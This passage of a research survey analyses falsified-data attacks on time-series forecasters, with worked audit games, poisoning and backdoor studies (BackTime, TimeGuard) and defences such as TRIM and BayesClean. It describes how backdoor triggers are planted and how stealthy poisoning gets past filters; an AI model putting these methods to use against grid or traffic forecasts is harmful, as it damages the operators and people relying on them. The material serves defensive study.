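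Anand, Hassan and Sandberg (2025), in *Feasibility of Randomized Detector Tuning for Attack Impact Mitigation*, give a different argument for random thresholds. They assume that the attacker does as much damage as each threshold allows. The damage rises with the threshold τ, but under certain conditions it rises more and more slowly. Switching between two thresholds then allows less damage on average than a fixed threshold set at their average. Anand and colleagues derive such conditions for two common kinds of monitor, and plot a case with one sensor in which switching increases the damage.

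In the formulas for a monitor with two sensors, the damage is proportional to √(2 ln τ). Switching evenly between τ = 10 and τ = 1,000 gives an average √(2 ln τ) of 2.93, compared with 3.53 for a fixed threshold with τ = 505, the mean of the two values.

This comparison is misleading if the defender cares about false alarms. If the defender picks one of the two thresholds at random at every time step, the strict threshold causes a false alarm about every 20 steps instead of every 505. A fixed threshold that also causes one every 20 steps or so allows damage of only 2.44, so it is better than randomising, at least when the attacker can adapt to each draw. In the model of Umsonst and colleagues, randomising helps because the attacker doesn't know the draw.

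Defenders can also switch between forecasting models. In *Task-Aware Game-Theoretic Scheduling for Morphence-MTD Framework in Time-Series Forecasting*, Mannava (2026) created a pool of neural forecasters by altering one base model, then used a game to calculate how often to use each. On electricity and climate data, this consistently performed better than choosing among them uniformly at random. It performed about as well as the best single model, so a defender who could identify that model would have gained little from switching.

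### Training a forecaster to expect undetected attacks

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, combine the choice of forecaster with a monitor in a single Stackelberg game. The defender commits to a forecaster f. The monitor has a false-alarm rate α on honest data, and the attacker may then use any falsification of the inputs that doesn't raise the alarm rate above α. The defender chooses f to minimise

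the maximum over undetected a of the average of ‖f(y + a) − actual values‖²

where y is the honest input and a is the falsification.

This objective compares the poisoned forecast with the actual outcome, so unlike the model-selection rule that Alfeld and colleagues suggested, it doesn't favour models that ignore the data.

Their forecaster is a neural state-space model called Spacetime. A state-space model keeps a running summary of the series, the state, and updates it with each new value. Spacetime has an encoder that processes past values and a decoder that produces the forecasts. Like the two-day model, the decoder uses its own predictions as inputs. Anand and Pappas prove that, under mild conditions, the decoder alone can match the best linear one-step forecast of a noisy AR process as closely as desired.

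They approximate the solution to the game by adversarial training:

1. Train the forecaster on honest data.
2. Take a sample of past inputs and falsify them step by step in the direction that raises the forecasting error, stopping before the monitor raises an alarm.
3. Continue training the forecaster on the falsified inputs, with the true later values as the correct answers.
4. Repeat the second and third steps.

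The attacks in the second step may not be the most harmful ones possible, so the trained forecaster has no guarantee against a better attacker. The method also assumes that the original history has not been poisoned, so its game does not cover an attacker who has already planted a backdoor there.

### Why some forecasters are more fragile

To find out which parts of the model make it vulnerable, Anand and Pappas simplify it until it is linear. The forecast is then Hu, where u is the list of inputs and H plays the same role as the forecast matrix M, so its largest singular value again determines the worst attack. (This analysis limits the size of the attack and leaves out the monitor.)

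The singular value doesn't show which part of the network is responsible, so they also bound it using ‖H‖₁, the largest column sum of absolute values. For a model that uses ℓ past values to forecast h steps,

‖H‖₁/√h ≤ largest singular value ≤ √ℓ × ‖H‖₁

In the two-day example, the largest column sum is 2.75 and the bounds are 1.94 and 3.89. The true value is 2.63.

Each entry of H contains repeated products of the model's internal matrices. If the repeated matrix is unstable, these products grow exponentially with the number of multiplications. An unstable encoder can therefore make the model more vulnerable as the input history gets longer, and an unstable feedback loop in the decoder can do the same as the forecast extends further ahead.

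A model with a single weight shows how the forecast horizon affects the damage from false data. Suppose each forecast is 0.9 times the value before it. One false unit in the latest value causes a total squared error of 3.9 over 12 steps and 4.2 over 24. This model is stable, so the error fades and forecasting further ahead adds little damage. If the weight is 1.05, the error grows at each step, and the total squared error is 24 over 12 steps and 101 over 24.

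Anand and Pappas tested these predictions with a linear forecaster of a noisy sine wave. The error under attack rose steadily with both the length of the history and the forecast horizon. But the test only partly supports the explanation. When they lengthened the history, the encoder was stable in every model, so an unstable encoder can't have caused the increase. When they extended the horizon, the feedback loop was almost exactly on the boundary of stability.

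The analysis also gives an upper bound that grows with the square root of the size of the decoder's state. In the test, increasing the state from 2 numbers to 6 raised the error only from 4.04 to 4.11, so this bound may not be very informative about real models.

### Results with unequal attacks

Anand and Pappas first tested adversarial training on the hourly electricity use of a single customer, forecasting 12 hours ahead from the previous 84. They used two monitors. The first was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. It raised an alarm when the reconstruction was poor, and caused four or five false alarms a month. The second raised an alarm when the forecasting error was too large, and caused two or three false alarms a year. For comparison, they trained a forecaster against attacks with a fixed size limit and no monitor.

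| Attacks used in training | Error on honest data | Size of test attack | Error under attack | Error per unit of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited by autoencoder | 46.4 | 634 | 224.9 | 0.35 |
| Limited by size | 46.4 | 397 | 153.9 | 0.39 |
| Limited by forecasting-error monitor | 46.2 | 236 | 107.9 | 0.46 |

Anand and Pappas conclude from the last column that the autoencoder gives the most robust forecaster, about 10 per cent better than ordinary training with a size limit. But the attacks differ in size by a factor of almost three, which affects the ratios. Each forecaster has an error of about 46 even without an attack, and dividing that error by a larger attack makes the ratio look better.

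Subtracting the error on honest data first changes the ratios to 0.28, 0.27 and 0.26, in the same order as the table. This reverses the ranking, but the differences are small. A defender would also care about the total damage, which was more than twice as high with the autoencoder as with the other monitor, even though the autoencoder caused about 20 times as many false alarms. The table also omits the original forecaster's performance under attack, so it can't show whether adversarial training helped.

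The tests on three other datasets are more informative because Anand and Pappas kept attacks the same size before and after adversarial training. All three tests used an autoencoder as the monitor.

| Dataset | Error on honest data, before → after | Error under attack, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.0121 → 0.0127 | 0.0692 → 0.0655 |
| River flow | 10.62 → 7.35 | 12.06 → 10.10 |
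| US births | 379.1 → 366.1 | 380.3 → 367.2 |

The error under attack fell by 5 per cent for traffic, 16 per cent for river flow and 3 per cent for births. For river flow, the whole improvement came from better forecasts on honest data, while the extra error due to the attack rose from 1.44 to 2.75. The attack on the births data had little effect before or after training. Only the traffic forecaster became noticeably more resistant, and it became slightly less accurate on honest data.

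Anand and Pappas also found that attackers could do substantial damage without access to the forecaster. On the traffic and births data, such an attack caused more error than one that used the model. Keeping the model secret therefore offers little protection, as Alfeld and colleagues assumed.

### What happens after an alarm

A forecaster that serves a power grid can't wait for an audit each time the monitor raises an alarm. In *Detect, Repair and Audit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose a system that repairs suspicious electricity data immediately and leaves the investigation for later.

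The monitor combines six small detectors, which use features such as the time of day and how well the model predicts the later part of its own input. A coordinator accepts or rejects each stretch of data based on their outputs. Shi and colleagues trained the detectors and the coordinator together with reinforcement learning, penalizing missed attacks, false alarms and slow decisions.

The best version of the detector had F1 scores between 0.92 and 1.00 across three datasets and two kinds of attack, while other versions scored as low as 0.78. The F1 score combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that were correct, and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

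In a comparison of ways to combine the detectors, the best method caught 96.2 per cent of attacks and wrongly rejected 2.2 per cent of honest data. The test data contained equal numbers of honest and falsified stretches, but if only one stretch in 1,000 were falsified, the same monitor would raise about 23 alarms per 1,000 stretches, and only about one would be real. A defender who audited every alarm would be auditing honest data about 96 per cent of the time.

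The tests also don't fully model a Stackelberg game. Shi and colleagues assume that attackers know in general how the defence works, but the attacks in their tests were not designed to evade this detector. An attacker who adapted to it might do better.

After an alarm, the system looks for a similar stretch of honest data from the same customer's past and uses it to decide how strongly to smooth the suspicious data. It then passes the smoothed version to the forecaster. This removed between 35 and 83 per cent of the squared error in the inputs, and between 9 and 89 per cent of the error in the forecasts.

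Unlike an audit, a repair is a guess, and it can damage honest data after a false alarm. Shi and colleagues therefore added a rule that blocks a repair when the customer's history contains nothing similar enough, and the system repeats recent values as its forecast instead. The rule slightly reduced the average benefit of repairs, but it cut the share of repairs that made the forecast noticeably worse from 5.4 to 2.1 per cent. Even with the rule, that share was 9.7 per cent for rare events. Unusual but honest data are the hardest case for the monitor and the repair, because both rely on past data.

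Detection and repair together took 8 milliseconds on average and at most 14.5, within the 16-millisecond limit that Shi and colleagues adopted from an industry standard.

The audit stage uses an AI agent to search device logs for signs of an attack. The agent must cite a specific log entry for each finding, and the system discards any finding whose entry doesn't match the log. A person then checks the report before anyone acts on it. Shi and colleagues tested this stage separately on 30 days of logs from a simulated power grid. Given examples of earlier attacks, the agent found 14 of 18 attacks and raised five false alerts. Fixed rules found 11 attacks and raised eight false alerts.

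The agent was best at finding malicious commands, catching all seven attacks of that kind. It found only two of the four attacks that altered measurements to mislead the control centre, and these are the closest to the data falsification in this report. Reading logs is also weaker than an audit against an independent source, because it may show that someone interfered with a measurement but doesn't supply the true value the forecaster needs.

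## When the training history is falsified

An attacker who falsifies the history changes the model, so the forecast matrix M is no longer fixed and the damage is much harder to calculate. Each value in a time series also enters the fit more than once, first as an outcome to predict and then as a predictor of later values.

### A history of three values

Suppose the defender has the series 4, 2, 1 and fits an AR(1) model without a constant, which predicts each value as θ times the previous one. The history supplies two training pairs, 4 followed by 2 and 2 followed by 1. Least squares gives

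θ = (4×2 + 2×1) / (4² + 2²) = 10/20 = 0.5

and the forecast for the next value is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

If the attacker raises the last value to 2, the weight θ becomes 12/20 = 0.6 and the forecast becomes 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. If the weight had been fixed at 0.5 beforehand, the same change would have given a forecast of 1.0, so the false input accounts for 0.5 of the 0.7 increase and the false weight for 0.2. If the attacker instead raises the middle value to 3, both training pairs change, so θ becomes (4×3 + 3×1) / (4² + 3²) = 15/25 = 0.6 and the forecast is also 0.6.

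| Falsified value | Forecast if lowered by 1 | Forecast if raised by 1 | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (4) | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Middle (2) | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Last (1) | 0 | 1.20 | 0.70 |

If the attacker can change one value by up to 1, a defender with one audit should check the last value. Checking it cuts the largest possible change in the forecast from 0.70 to 0.21, while checking either of the other two values leaves it at 0.70.

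The effect of a falsification on the forecast isn't proportional to its size. Raising the last value by 2 moves the forecast by 1.6, more than twice as far as raising it by 1. Raising the middle value from 2 to 8 leaves the forecast unchanged, because θ is again 40/80 = 0.5.

Unlike with a fitted linear model, the best record to audit also depends on the honest values, which the defender doesn't have. The history 3, 1, 2 gives the same weight of 0.5 and a forecast of 1. The attacker does the most harm by lowering the middle value to 0, which makes both the weight and the forecast 0. Falsifying the last value moves the forecast by at most 0.8, so the defender should check the middle value.

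How long the defender will keep the model also matters, because once new honest values arrive, the falsified data harms forecasts only through the fitted weight. In the series 4, 2, 1, lowering the middle value by 1 cuts the weight from 0.5 to 0.29, but the same change to the last value cuts it only to 0.4. A defender should therefore check the last value when refitting the model every day, but the middle value when refitting once a year.

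### A problem with three layers

The full game has three steps:

1. The defender chooses which records to audit.
2. The attacker falsifies some of the others.
3. The defender fits the model to the resulting history and makes the forecast.

Write v for the honest history and F(v) for the forecast that the defender gets by fitting a model to v and then applying it. If the defender can audit k records, the task is to choose a set S of k records that minimises

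the maximum over a in A(S) of D(F(v + a) − F(v))

where A(S) contains every permitted falsification that leaves the records in S alone, and D is the defender's loss. F contains a minimisation of its own, because fitting means finding the weights with the smallest training error. The defender doesn't know v, so they must also prepare for a range of possible histories or rely on a guess.

Alfeld and colleagues proved in 2017 that a defender who prepares for the most harmful falsification needn't consider every possible target. Their proof uses only the forecast that each falsification produces, so it also covers F, as long as the same history always gives the same model. But the singular-value method for finding the worst attack no longer works. There are also many more records to choose from, since a history is much longer than a list of inputs. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10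 records out of 1,000, and each requires solving a separate attack problem.

### Who leads

Most papers on poisoned training data make the attacker the leader. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) models an attacker who adds false points to the history, anticipating the weights that the defender will fit. *Attacking Data Transforming Learners at Training Time* (Alfeld, Vartanian and colleagues, 2019) also puts the attacker at the upper level of a bilevel problem, with the fitting at the lower level.

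The defender in these papers is little more than a fitting procedure. If the attacker knows the procedure in advance, the defender has in effect already committed to it. The papers therefore solve only the second and third steps of the game above.

Lu and colleagues tried both orders on classifiers of handwritten digits, with false images equal to 3 per cent of the training data. The attack did less damage when the defender led:

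| Classifier | Accuracy lost, attacker leads | Accuracy lost, defender leads |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 points | 2.56 points |
| Simple neural network | 1.50 points | 1.06 points |
| Convolutional network | 1.11 points | 0.47 points |

Neither order included an audit, and the results may not carry over to forecasters.

Ou and Samavi derive their random filters from a game in which both sides move at once, and they suggest auditing as future work. In the audit games of Blocki and colleagues, the defender leads with an inspection plan, but nobody fits a model afterwards. Kim and colleagues' proposal for auditing human feedback comes closest to the three-layer problem. They note that the attacker has to corrupt the data before anyone can audit it, but the defender still leads by committing to the audit policy beforehand.

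### Attacks on a fitted regression

The 2019 paper by Alfeld and colleagues deals directly with time series. In its example, a company owner wants a buyer to forecast high profits, so the owner moves sales or large purchases from one quarter to another to make profits appear to be recovering. Some of this is legal, and an audit of the accounts might find nothing false.

In the experiment, the defender fitted AR(7) models to 100 artificial series of 100 values each. The attacker wanted the defender to arrive at a target set of seven weights, and its loss was half the squared distance between the fitted weights and the target.

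| Distance to target before the attack | Loss with no attack | Average loss, budget 0.25 | Average loss, budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| 1.40 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| 1.51 | 1.15 | 0.72 | 0.58 |

The budget limits the square root of the sum of squared changes. A budget of 0.25 is small for a series whose random shocks have a standard deviation of 1, yet it halved the loss for the nearest targets. An eightfold increase in the budget added comparatively little. The loss rises much faster than the distance to the target. Much of this comes from squaring the distance, although the paper calls it surprising. Between the nearest and farthest targets, the loss rises by 0.31 without an attack and by 0.33 with the smallest budget.

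This experiment did not include an audit. The attack calculates how much a small change in each original value would move the fitted weights, and a defender could do the same calculation for the forecast to decide which values to check. In the series 4, 2, 1, a small increase in each value changes the forecast at rates of −0.10, 0.15 and 0.60, so the largest rate correctly identifies the last value as the one to check. In 3, 1, 2, the rates are −0.4, 0.8 and 0.7, which correctly identify the middle value. The rates are less reliable for large lies, and the defender has to calculate them from data that may already be false.

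Jagielski and colleagues studied ordinary regression, where each record is a separate case, such as a patient or a house. They tested their attack on data about doses of the blood thinner warfarin, loan interest rates and house prices, with up to 20 per cent of the training data false. In the worst case, the attack multiplied the squared prediction error by 155.7. In the warfarin data, it changed the predicted dose for three quarters of patients by an average of 93 per cent.

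Their defence, TRIM, is a filter. It fits a model to all the data, keeps the points with the smallest errors, refits the model to those points, and repeats until the selection stops changing. With TRIM, the median attack raised the squared error by only 6.1 per cent, though a fifth of attacks raised it by more than 27 per cent. (An earlier version of the paper gave better results because of a programming error.)

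TRIM also guarantees a limit on the model's error. Suppose n points are honest and αn are false, with α below 1, and the filter keeps the n points that a single model can fit best. At least (1 − α)n of these must be honest. The total error on the kept points can't exceed the honest model's total error on the n honest points, because the filter could have kept exactly those. In a regression without a penalty on large weights, the average squared error on the honest points the filter keeps is therefore at most 1/(1 − α) times what it would have been without an attack, or 1.25 times when α = 0.2.

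The guarantee doesn't cover the honest points that the filter throws out, and it assumes the filter finds the best possible selection, which TRIM may not do. In the experiments with α = 0.2, the error on one dataset reached 2.39 times its level with honest data.

### When a filter makes things worse

A time series is harder to filter because one false value affects several training pairs. In the history 4, 3, 1, the attacker has raised the middle value from 2 to 3. The fitted weight is 0.6, whereas the true history would give 0.5. The model predicts 2.4 where the history has 3, and 1.8 where it has 1, so the second pair has the larger error. A filter that drops that pair keeps only 4 followed by 3, which raises the weight to 0.75 and makes the model worse. An audit of the middle value would have corrected both pairs.

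An AR model of order d uses most values in d + 1 training pairs, once as the outcome and d times as a predictor. An attacker who falsifies one value in six can therefore contaminate every training pair of an AR(5) model, leaving no clean pairs for a filter that requires most pairs to be clean.

Filters can also fail when the records are separate. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, studied an attacker who wants to do damage without being noticed. The attacker leads again, and maximises

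s × (error of the poisoned model) − (1 − s) × (risk of detection)

after rescaling the two parts so that neither dominates. With s = 1 the attacker cares only about damage, and with s = 0.1 mostly about staying hidden. The attacker knows the training data and the model but not which filter the defender uses.

TRIM and two other robust methods, Huber and SEVER, were tested on data about loans, heart disease, house prices and the energy use of appliances. Stealthier attacks did less damage to an unprotected model, but when s was 0.1, the model did worse with most of the defences than with none. Even against the attacker who cared only about damage, some defences helped only when less than about 15 per cent of the data was false.

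This is probably because many small falsifications pull the model towards themselves. Genuine points may then have larger errors than false ones, so the filter removes genuine points instead. In an artificial example, this happened to TRIM once about 24 per cent of the points were false, even though it was given the number of false points.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a defence called BayesClean, which uses a regression model that estimates its uncertainty. BayesClean accepts points close to the model's prediction, rejects points far from it, and flags those in between for inspection. When false points conflict with the genuine ones, the model's estimated uncertainty grows, so the accepted range widens and BayesClean rejects fewer genuine points. It doesn't require an estimate of how much of the data is false. It did better than most other defences when more than about 20 to 30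 per cent of the data was false, and was competitive at lower shares. Defending neural networks was harder, and the defences often made them worse.

The middle group is in effect a list of records to audit. But in the experiments BayesClean rejected these points, so the results show how well it works as a filter, not how much an audit would add. The attacks also weren't designed to evade BayesClean.

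### Backdoors in neural forecasters

An attacker who plants a backdoor wants the model to forecast normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its inputs, and then to forecast whatever the attacker chose. The attacker combines both kinds of poisoning, falsifying the history to teach the model the trigger and later falsifying live data to include it. Ordinary accuracy tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor because they don't contain the trigger.

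*BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) planted backdoors in models that forecast many related series at once, such as traffic at different points on a road network. The attacker leads, using a substitute model to predict what the defender's training will produce. The attack inserted triggers at 3 per cent of the time steps in 30 per cent of the series. Each trigger lasted four steps, and a false pattern of seven steps followed it.

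| Dataset | Error on honest inputs, before → after | Distance from attacker's target, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic (PEMS03) | 17.3 → 18.2 | 35.6 → 17.5 |
| Traffic (PEMS04) | 24.3 → 22.6 | 46.8 → 26.2 |
| Traffic (PEMS08) | 19.3 → 19.7 | 40.7 → 21.5 |
| Weather | 12.8 → 8.4 | 94.4 → 15.5 |
| Electricity (ETTm1) | 1.25 → 1.14 | 2.58 → 1.41 |

The forecasts moved much closer to the attacker's target, while accuracy on clean inputs changed little or improved. The "before" distances were measured on inputs without a trigger, so some of the drop in distance may come from the altered inputs rather than the backdoor. A crude attack with random triggers also did a lot of damage, cutting the distance on PEMS03 to 22.0.

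Two anomaly detectors had little success finding the falsified periods. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.50 and 0.55, except for one score of 0.65 on the weather data.

In this attack, the false pattern comes straight after the trigger and at the same time in every targeted series. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) removes these restrictions. An attacker could insert a trigger at 6:00 p.m. so that the model forecasts a jam on the side roads at 6:30 and on the main road at 7:00. When the target pattern could appear at any position, the paper's best attack brought forecasts closer to it than BackTime did on all five datasets, with an average distance of 3.5 instead of 23.2 on weather data and 17.2 instead of 22.0 on PEMS03. The version that did best on weather data was less accurate on honest inputs, with an error of 15.6 compared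 with 10.7 for BackTime. An anomaly detector again scored close to 0.5.

Liu and colleagues also suggest that an attacker could create the trigger physically, by controlling the traffic at an intersection. As with the paper mill's heaters, an audit of the live inputs would then find nothing false, so the defender would have to find the backdoor in the training history.

### Thirteen defences and TimeGuard

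Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TimeGuard*, adapted thirteen existing backdoor defences to forecasting and found that most gave little protection. Several filters assess a whole stretch of data at once, but the attacker falsifies only some of the series, so the clean series mask the falsified ones. Other defences look for examples that the model learns unusually quickly, but in forecasting the errors on falsified and clean examples became similar within a few rounds of training.

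Their own defence, TimeGuard, judges each series separately. It starts training on a small pool of data that looks reliable and gradually adds more. The table shows some results for the BackTime attack on PEMS03. A good defence keeps the error low and the distance from the target high.

| Defence | Needs verified data? | Error on honest inputs | Distance from attacker's target |
|---|---|---|---|
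| None | No | 17.6 | 14.2 |
| Spectral (a filter) | No | 18.7 | 15.2 |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | 18.9 | 18.2 |
| Fine-pruning | Yes | 18.7 | 19.7 |
| PDB | Yes | 19.0 | 22.4 |
| TimeGuard | No | 18.0 | 39.3 |

TimeGuard gave the best protection here and increased the error on honest inputs by only 2.5 per cent. Nearly all the protection disappeared when it evaluated all the series together. Its advantage was much smaller on the electricity data, where its distance was 1.44 and PDB's was 1.42, and the error on honest inputs rose by 14 per cent. Training took about 58 per cent longer than with no defence.

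A forecast can be far from the attacker's target and still be wrong. Against random triggers on PEMS03, TimeGuard raised the distance from the target from 17.8 to 104.7. Lin and colleagues tested partly different models on the same data, and their unpoisoned forecaster was only 35.6 from the target. The trigger may therefore still have been distorting TimeGuard's forecasts, which would suit an attacker who only wants to cause disruption.

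Three of the thirteen defences look for triggers in live inputs. The best of them scored 0.55 on average, where random guessing scores 0.5, and the three made forecasting about 4 to 100 times slower.

### Where an audit could help

These studies compare filters and training methods. Some of their findings are useful to an auditor, but they don't show which records a defender should audit. Kim and colleagues make the same complaint about defences for human feedback, which rely on outlier detection or unplanned manual review and give no guidance on how to use a limited number of audits.

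All the older defences that gave partial protection in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues need a set of verified data, which an audit could supply. The audit would have to verify enough typical records to retrain or correct the model, but it wouldn't have to find the false ones. A representative sample suits this purpose, whereas a defender who wants to limit the damage directly should check the most influential records.

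Lin and colleagues found that backdoors took hold most easily at times when a model trained on clean data forecasts badly, so their attack falsifies the data from those times. Liu and colleagues use the same rule. This suggests that attackers are likely to target such periods, so a defender could audit them more often while keeping some random checks for the rest of the history.

Random checks may work especially well against an attacker who has to falsify many values. In the BackTime experiments, the attacker falsified about 1 to 10 per cent of all values, depending on how much the triggers and patterns overlapped. At those rates, a defender would need about 30 to 330 random checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false value, however long the history is. Finding one gives the defender a reason not to train on the data, though it doesn't repair the rest.

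The same applies to the stealthy attacks on regression, in which the attacker spreads the damage over many small falsifications to get past the filter. If a fifth of the records are false, ten random checks have an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one. But the independent source has to be accurate enough to expose a small falsification. If it is only accurate to within 5 per cent, the auditor can't tell a 3 per cent falsification from a measurement error.

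## How an uncertain attacker chooses

An attacker often has to falsify data without knowing exactly how the defender's model works or which values the defender will audit. The attacker can form beliefs about both and choose the falsification with the highest expected gain. How much the uncertainty hurts the attacker depends on what the defender keeps secret. In the two-day example, hiding which day will be inspected cuts the defender's loss nearly in half, while hiding the model may barely reduce it.

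### The attacker's problem

Suppose the attacker is unsure of the forecast matrix M and of S, the set of values the defender will audit. For a linear forecaster, the attacker then chooses the falsification a that maximises

average of G(M·D_S·a) − g(a) − F × (chance that S includes a false value)

The matrix D_S sets the audited entries of a to zero, so M·D_S·a is the change in the forecast that remains after the audit. G is the attacker's gain from that change, g is the cost of effort, and F is the fine for being caught. The average is taken over all combinations of model and audit, weighted by the probability the attacker assigns to each.

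The problem is simplest if the attacker gains what the defender loses, the squared lies add up to at most 1, and there is no penalty for lying. The expected gain is then a′Ba, where B is the average of D_S M′M D_S, and the attacker can expect to gain at most the largest eigenvalue of B. B is the matrix S from the choice of random inspections, with the attacker's beliefs in place of the actual odds.

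In the two-day example, suppose an attacker knows the model and thinks the defender will inspect Thursday with probability q and Wednesday otherwise. A full-sized lie has an expected gain of 3.25q if it is about Wednesday and 3.81(1 − q) if it is about Thursday. The attacker falsifies Wednesday's price if q is above 0.54 and Thursday's if it is below. At 0.54, which is the value of q the defender chose earlier, both lies have an expected gain of 1.75.

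### Hiding the audit

Keeping a random draw secret saves the defender 1.50 compared with announcing a Thursday inspection. Hiding the odds as well does not guarantee any further saving.

If there is a fine, keeping the inspection odds secret can even harm the defender. With a fine of 5, the attacker expects to gain from falsifying Wednesday's price only if they think q is above 0.61, and from falsifying Thursday's only if they think it is below 0.43. An attacker who believes q lies between these values leaves the data alone. Suppose the defender inspects Thursday 52 per cent of the time. Publishing this figure deters the attack. If the defender keeps it secret and the attacker guesses 70 per cent, the attacker falsifies Wednesday's price, and the defender's expected loss is 1.69. The attacker also loses on average after the fine, but that doesn't improve the defender's forecast.

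The defender can also inspect the same day every time and keep that secret, but the result then depends on the attacker's guess. If the defender always inspects Thursday, an attacker who guesses that q is 0.5 falsifies Thursday's price and achieves nothing, while one who guesses 0.6 falsifies Wednesday's and causes the full loss of 3.25.

The bet also gets worse with repetition. In a game with ten weekly forecasts and no fines, an attacker might start out thinking that the defender always inspects the same day and that either day is equally likely. In the first week the attacker falsifies Thursday's price, sees from the published forecast that this had no effect, and switches to Wednesday's for the other nine weeks. The defender loses about 29 in total. If the defender instead draws the day to inspect at random each week, the expected total loss is 17.5, and the attacker learns nothing useful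 from earlier draws.

### Hiding the model

Suppose the defender audits nothing, and the attacker doesn't know whether the weight on the latest price is 1.5 or 0.5. The two values are equally likely, and the other weight is −1.0 in both cases. An attacker who knew the weight could cause a loss of 6.92 if it were 1.5 and 1.28 if it were 0.5, or 4.10 on average. An attacker who doesn't know it does best by understating Wednesday's price by 0.70 and overstating Thursday's by 0.71. This causes an average loss of 4.03, so keeping the weight secret reduces the defender's average loss by only 0.07.

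The saving is small because most of the possible damage occurs when the weight is 1.5, and the compromise attack is almost ideal for that case. It causes a loss of 6.91 when the weight is 1.5 and 1.15 when it is 0.5.

Keeping the model secret protects the forecaster much more when the best attacks on the possible models conflict. Suppose the weight is either 1.5 or −1.5. The worst loss is 6.92 in both cases, but the attacker should falsify the two prices in opposite directions if the weight is 1.5 and in the same direction if it is −1.5. A combination that works against one model largely cancels out against the other. An attacker who doesn't know the weight does best by falsifying only Thursday's price, which causes a loss of 3.81.

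Real attackers can often rule out this kind of ambiguity. Someone attacking a price forecaster can be fairly sure that the latest price has a large positive weight, as it did in the futures markets that Alfeld and colleagues tested in 2017. The weight's sign is harder to guess when the series consists of daily price changes, which tend to be only weakly correlated.

Keeping the model secret can also hide which day the defender inspects. With the earlier weights of 1.5 and 0.5, suppose the defender inspects whichever day is better for the model in use, which is Thursday if the weight is 1.5 and Wednesday if it is 0.5. An attacker who knows the weight falsifies the price on the other day and causes an average loss of 2.03. An attacker who doesn't know it falsifies Wednesday's price, hoping that the weight is 1.5, and causes an average loss of 1.63. Secrecy now reduces the average loss by a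 fifth, compared with 2 per cent when there was no inspection. The defender must also hide the inspected day, because anyone who learns it can infer the weight.

| What the attacker may or may not know | Loss if they know it | Loss if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Weight is 1.5 or 0.5, no inspection | 4.10 | 4.03 |
| Weight is 1.5 or −1.5, no inspection | 6.92 | 3.81 |
| Weight is 1.5 or 0.5, best day for that weight inspected | 2.03 | 1.63 |
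| Inspected day (always Thursday if known, random if not), weight is 1.5 | 3.25 | 1.75 |

In all these cases the attacker wants to do as much harm as possible and has accurate beliefs about the odds, so ignorance can only reduce the harm. Neither condition always holds. Consider an attacker with no limit on lying who wants to raise Friday's forecast by 1 and leave Saturday's unchanged. If they know the weight is 1.5, they succeed, and the defender's loss is 1. If they wrongly believe it is 0.5, they understate Wednesday's price by 0.75 and overstate Thursday's by 0.5. Friday's forecast then rises by 1.5 and Saturday's by 1.75, for a loss of 5.31, so the defender is worse off than if the model had been public. An attacker who recognised that either weight was equally likely would tell smaller lies, and the loss would average 0.50.

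Attackers may also need very little knowledge of the model. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Tan and Zhang, 2019) designs attacks on forecasts of electricity load, the total demand on a grid, for an attacker who knows none of the model's parameters. The attacker falsifies temperature data. Load forecasters mostly get this data from outside services, so it may be easier to tamper with than the grid's own records. Other attackers can study the forecaster before they act. Chen and Zhu's attacker, for example, estimates unknown equations from observed behaviour.

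### Where the attacker's beliefs come from

So far the probabilities have been given. An attacker who tries to work out q by reasoning about the defender will find that each round of reasoning reverses the previous answer. A defender who follows the rule for fixed inspections will inspect Thursday, so the attacker should falsify Wednesday's price. But a defender who expects this will inspect Wednesday, so the attacker should falsify Thursday's price instead, and so on.

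Game theory looks for an equilibrium, which usually requires each side to know the other's aims. Adversarial risk analysis (ARA) is a Bayesian method without that requirement. One player assigns probabilities to the opponent's possible choices and then maximises expected gain. *Manipulating Hidden-Markov-Model Inferences by Corrupting Batch Data* (Caballero, Camacho and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to find these probabilities. The attacker guesses the defender's aims and beliefs, then solves the defender's decision problem under that guess. Repeating this with many different guesses shows how often each defence is the best choice, and the attacker uses these frequencies as the probabilities. An attacker with very little information can instead estimate the probabilities directly.

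The attacker's choice is only as reliable as its guesses about the defender. In the two-day example, suppose the attacker gives a 60 per cent chance to a defender who inspects Thursday and a 40 per cent chance to one who has thought a step further and inspects Wednesday. Then q = 0.6, and the attacker falsifies Wednesday's price. Shifting 10 percentage points from the first defender to the second reverses the decision.

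*Adversarial Forecasting Through Adversarial Risk Analysis Within a DDDAS Framework* (Ekin, Naveiro and Camacho, 2022) applies ARA to an autoregressive forecaster, using electricity load as its example. DDDAS stands for dynamic data driven applications systems, in which a running model takes in new measurements and can also influence what gets measured next. The attacker has incomplete information and solves a decision problem to choose which falsified data will change the forecast to their advantage. The paper also discusses how the defender could limit the damage. Ekin's talk on the same approach, *Adversarial forecasting*, describes an attacker who manipulates data in a batch, like someone who rewrites the account books at the end of the week.

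A defender can create uncertainty deliberately. *Design of Load Forecast Systems Resilient Against Cyber-Attacks* (Barreto and Koutsoukos, 2019) studies a defender who randomly selects which sensors feed a load forecast, so the attacker doesn't know whether a falsified sensor will be used. Load forecasts are a natural target because mistakes cost money. Electricity retailers buy at changing market prices and mostly sell at a flat rate, so they bear the risk.

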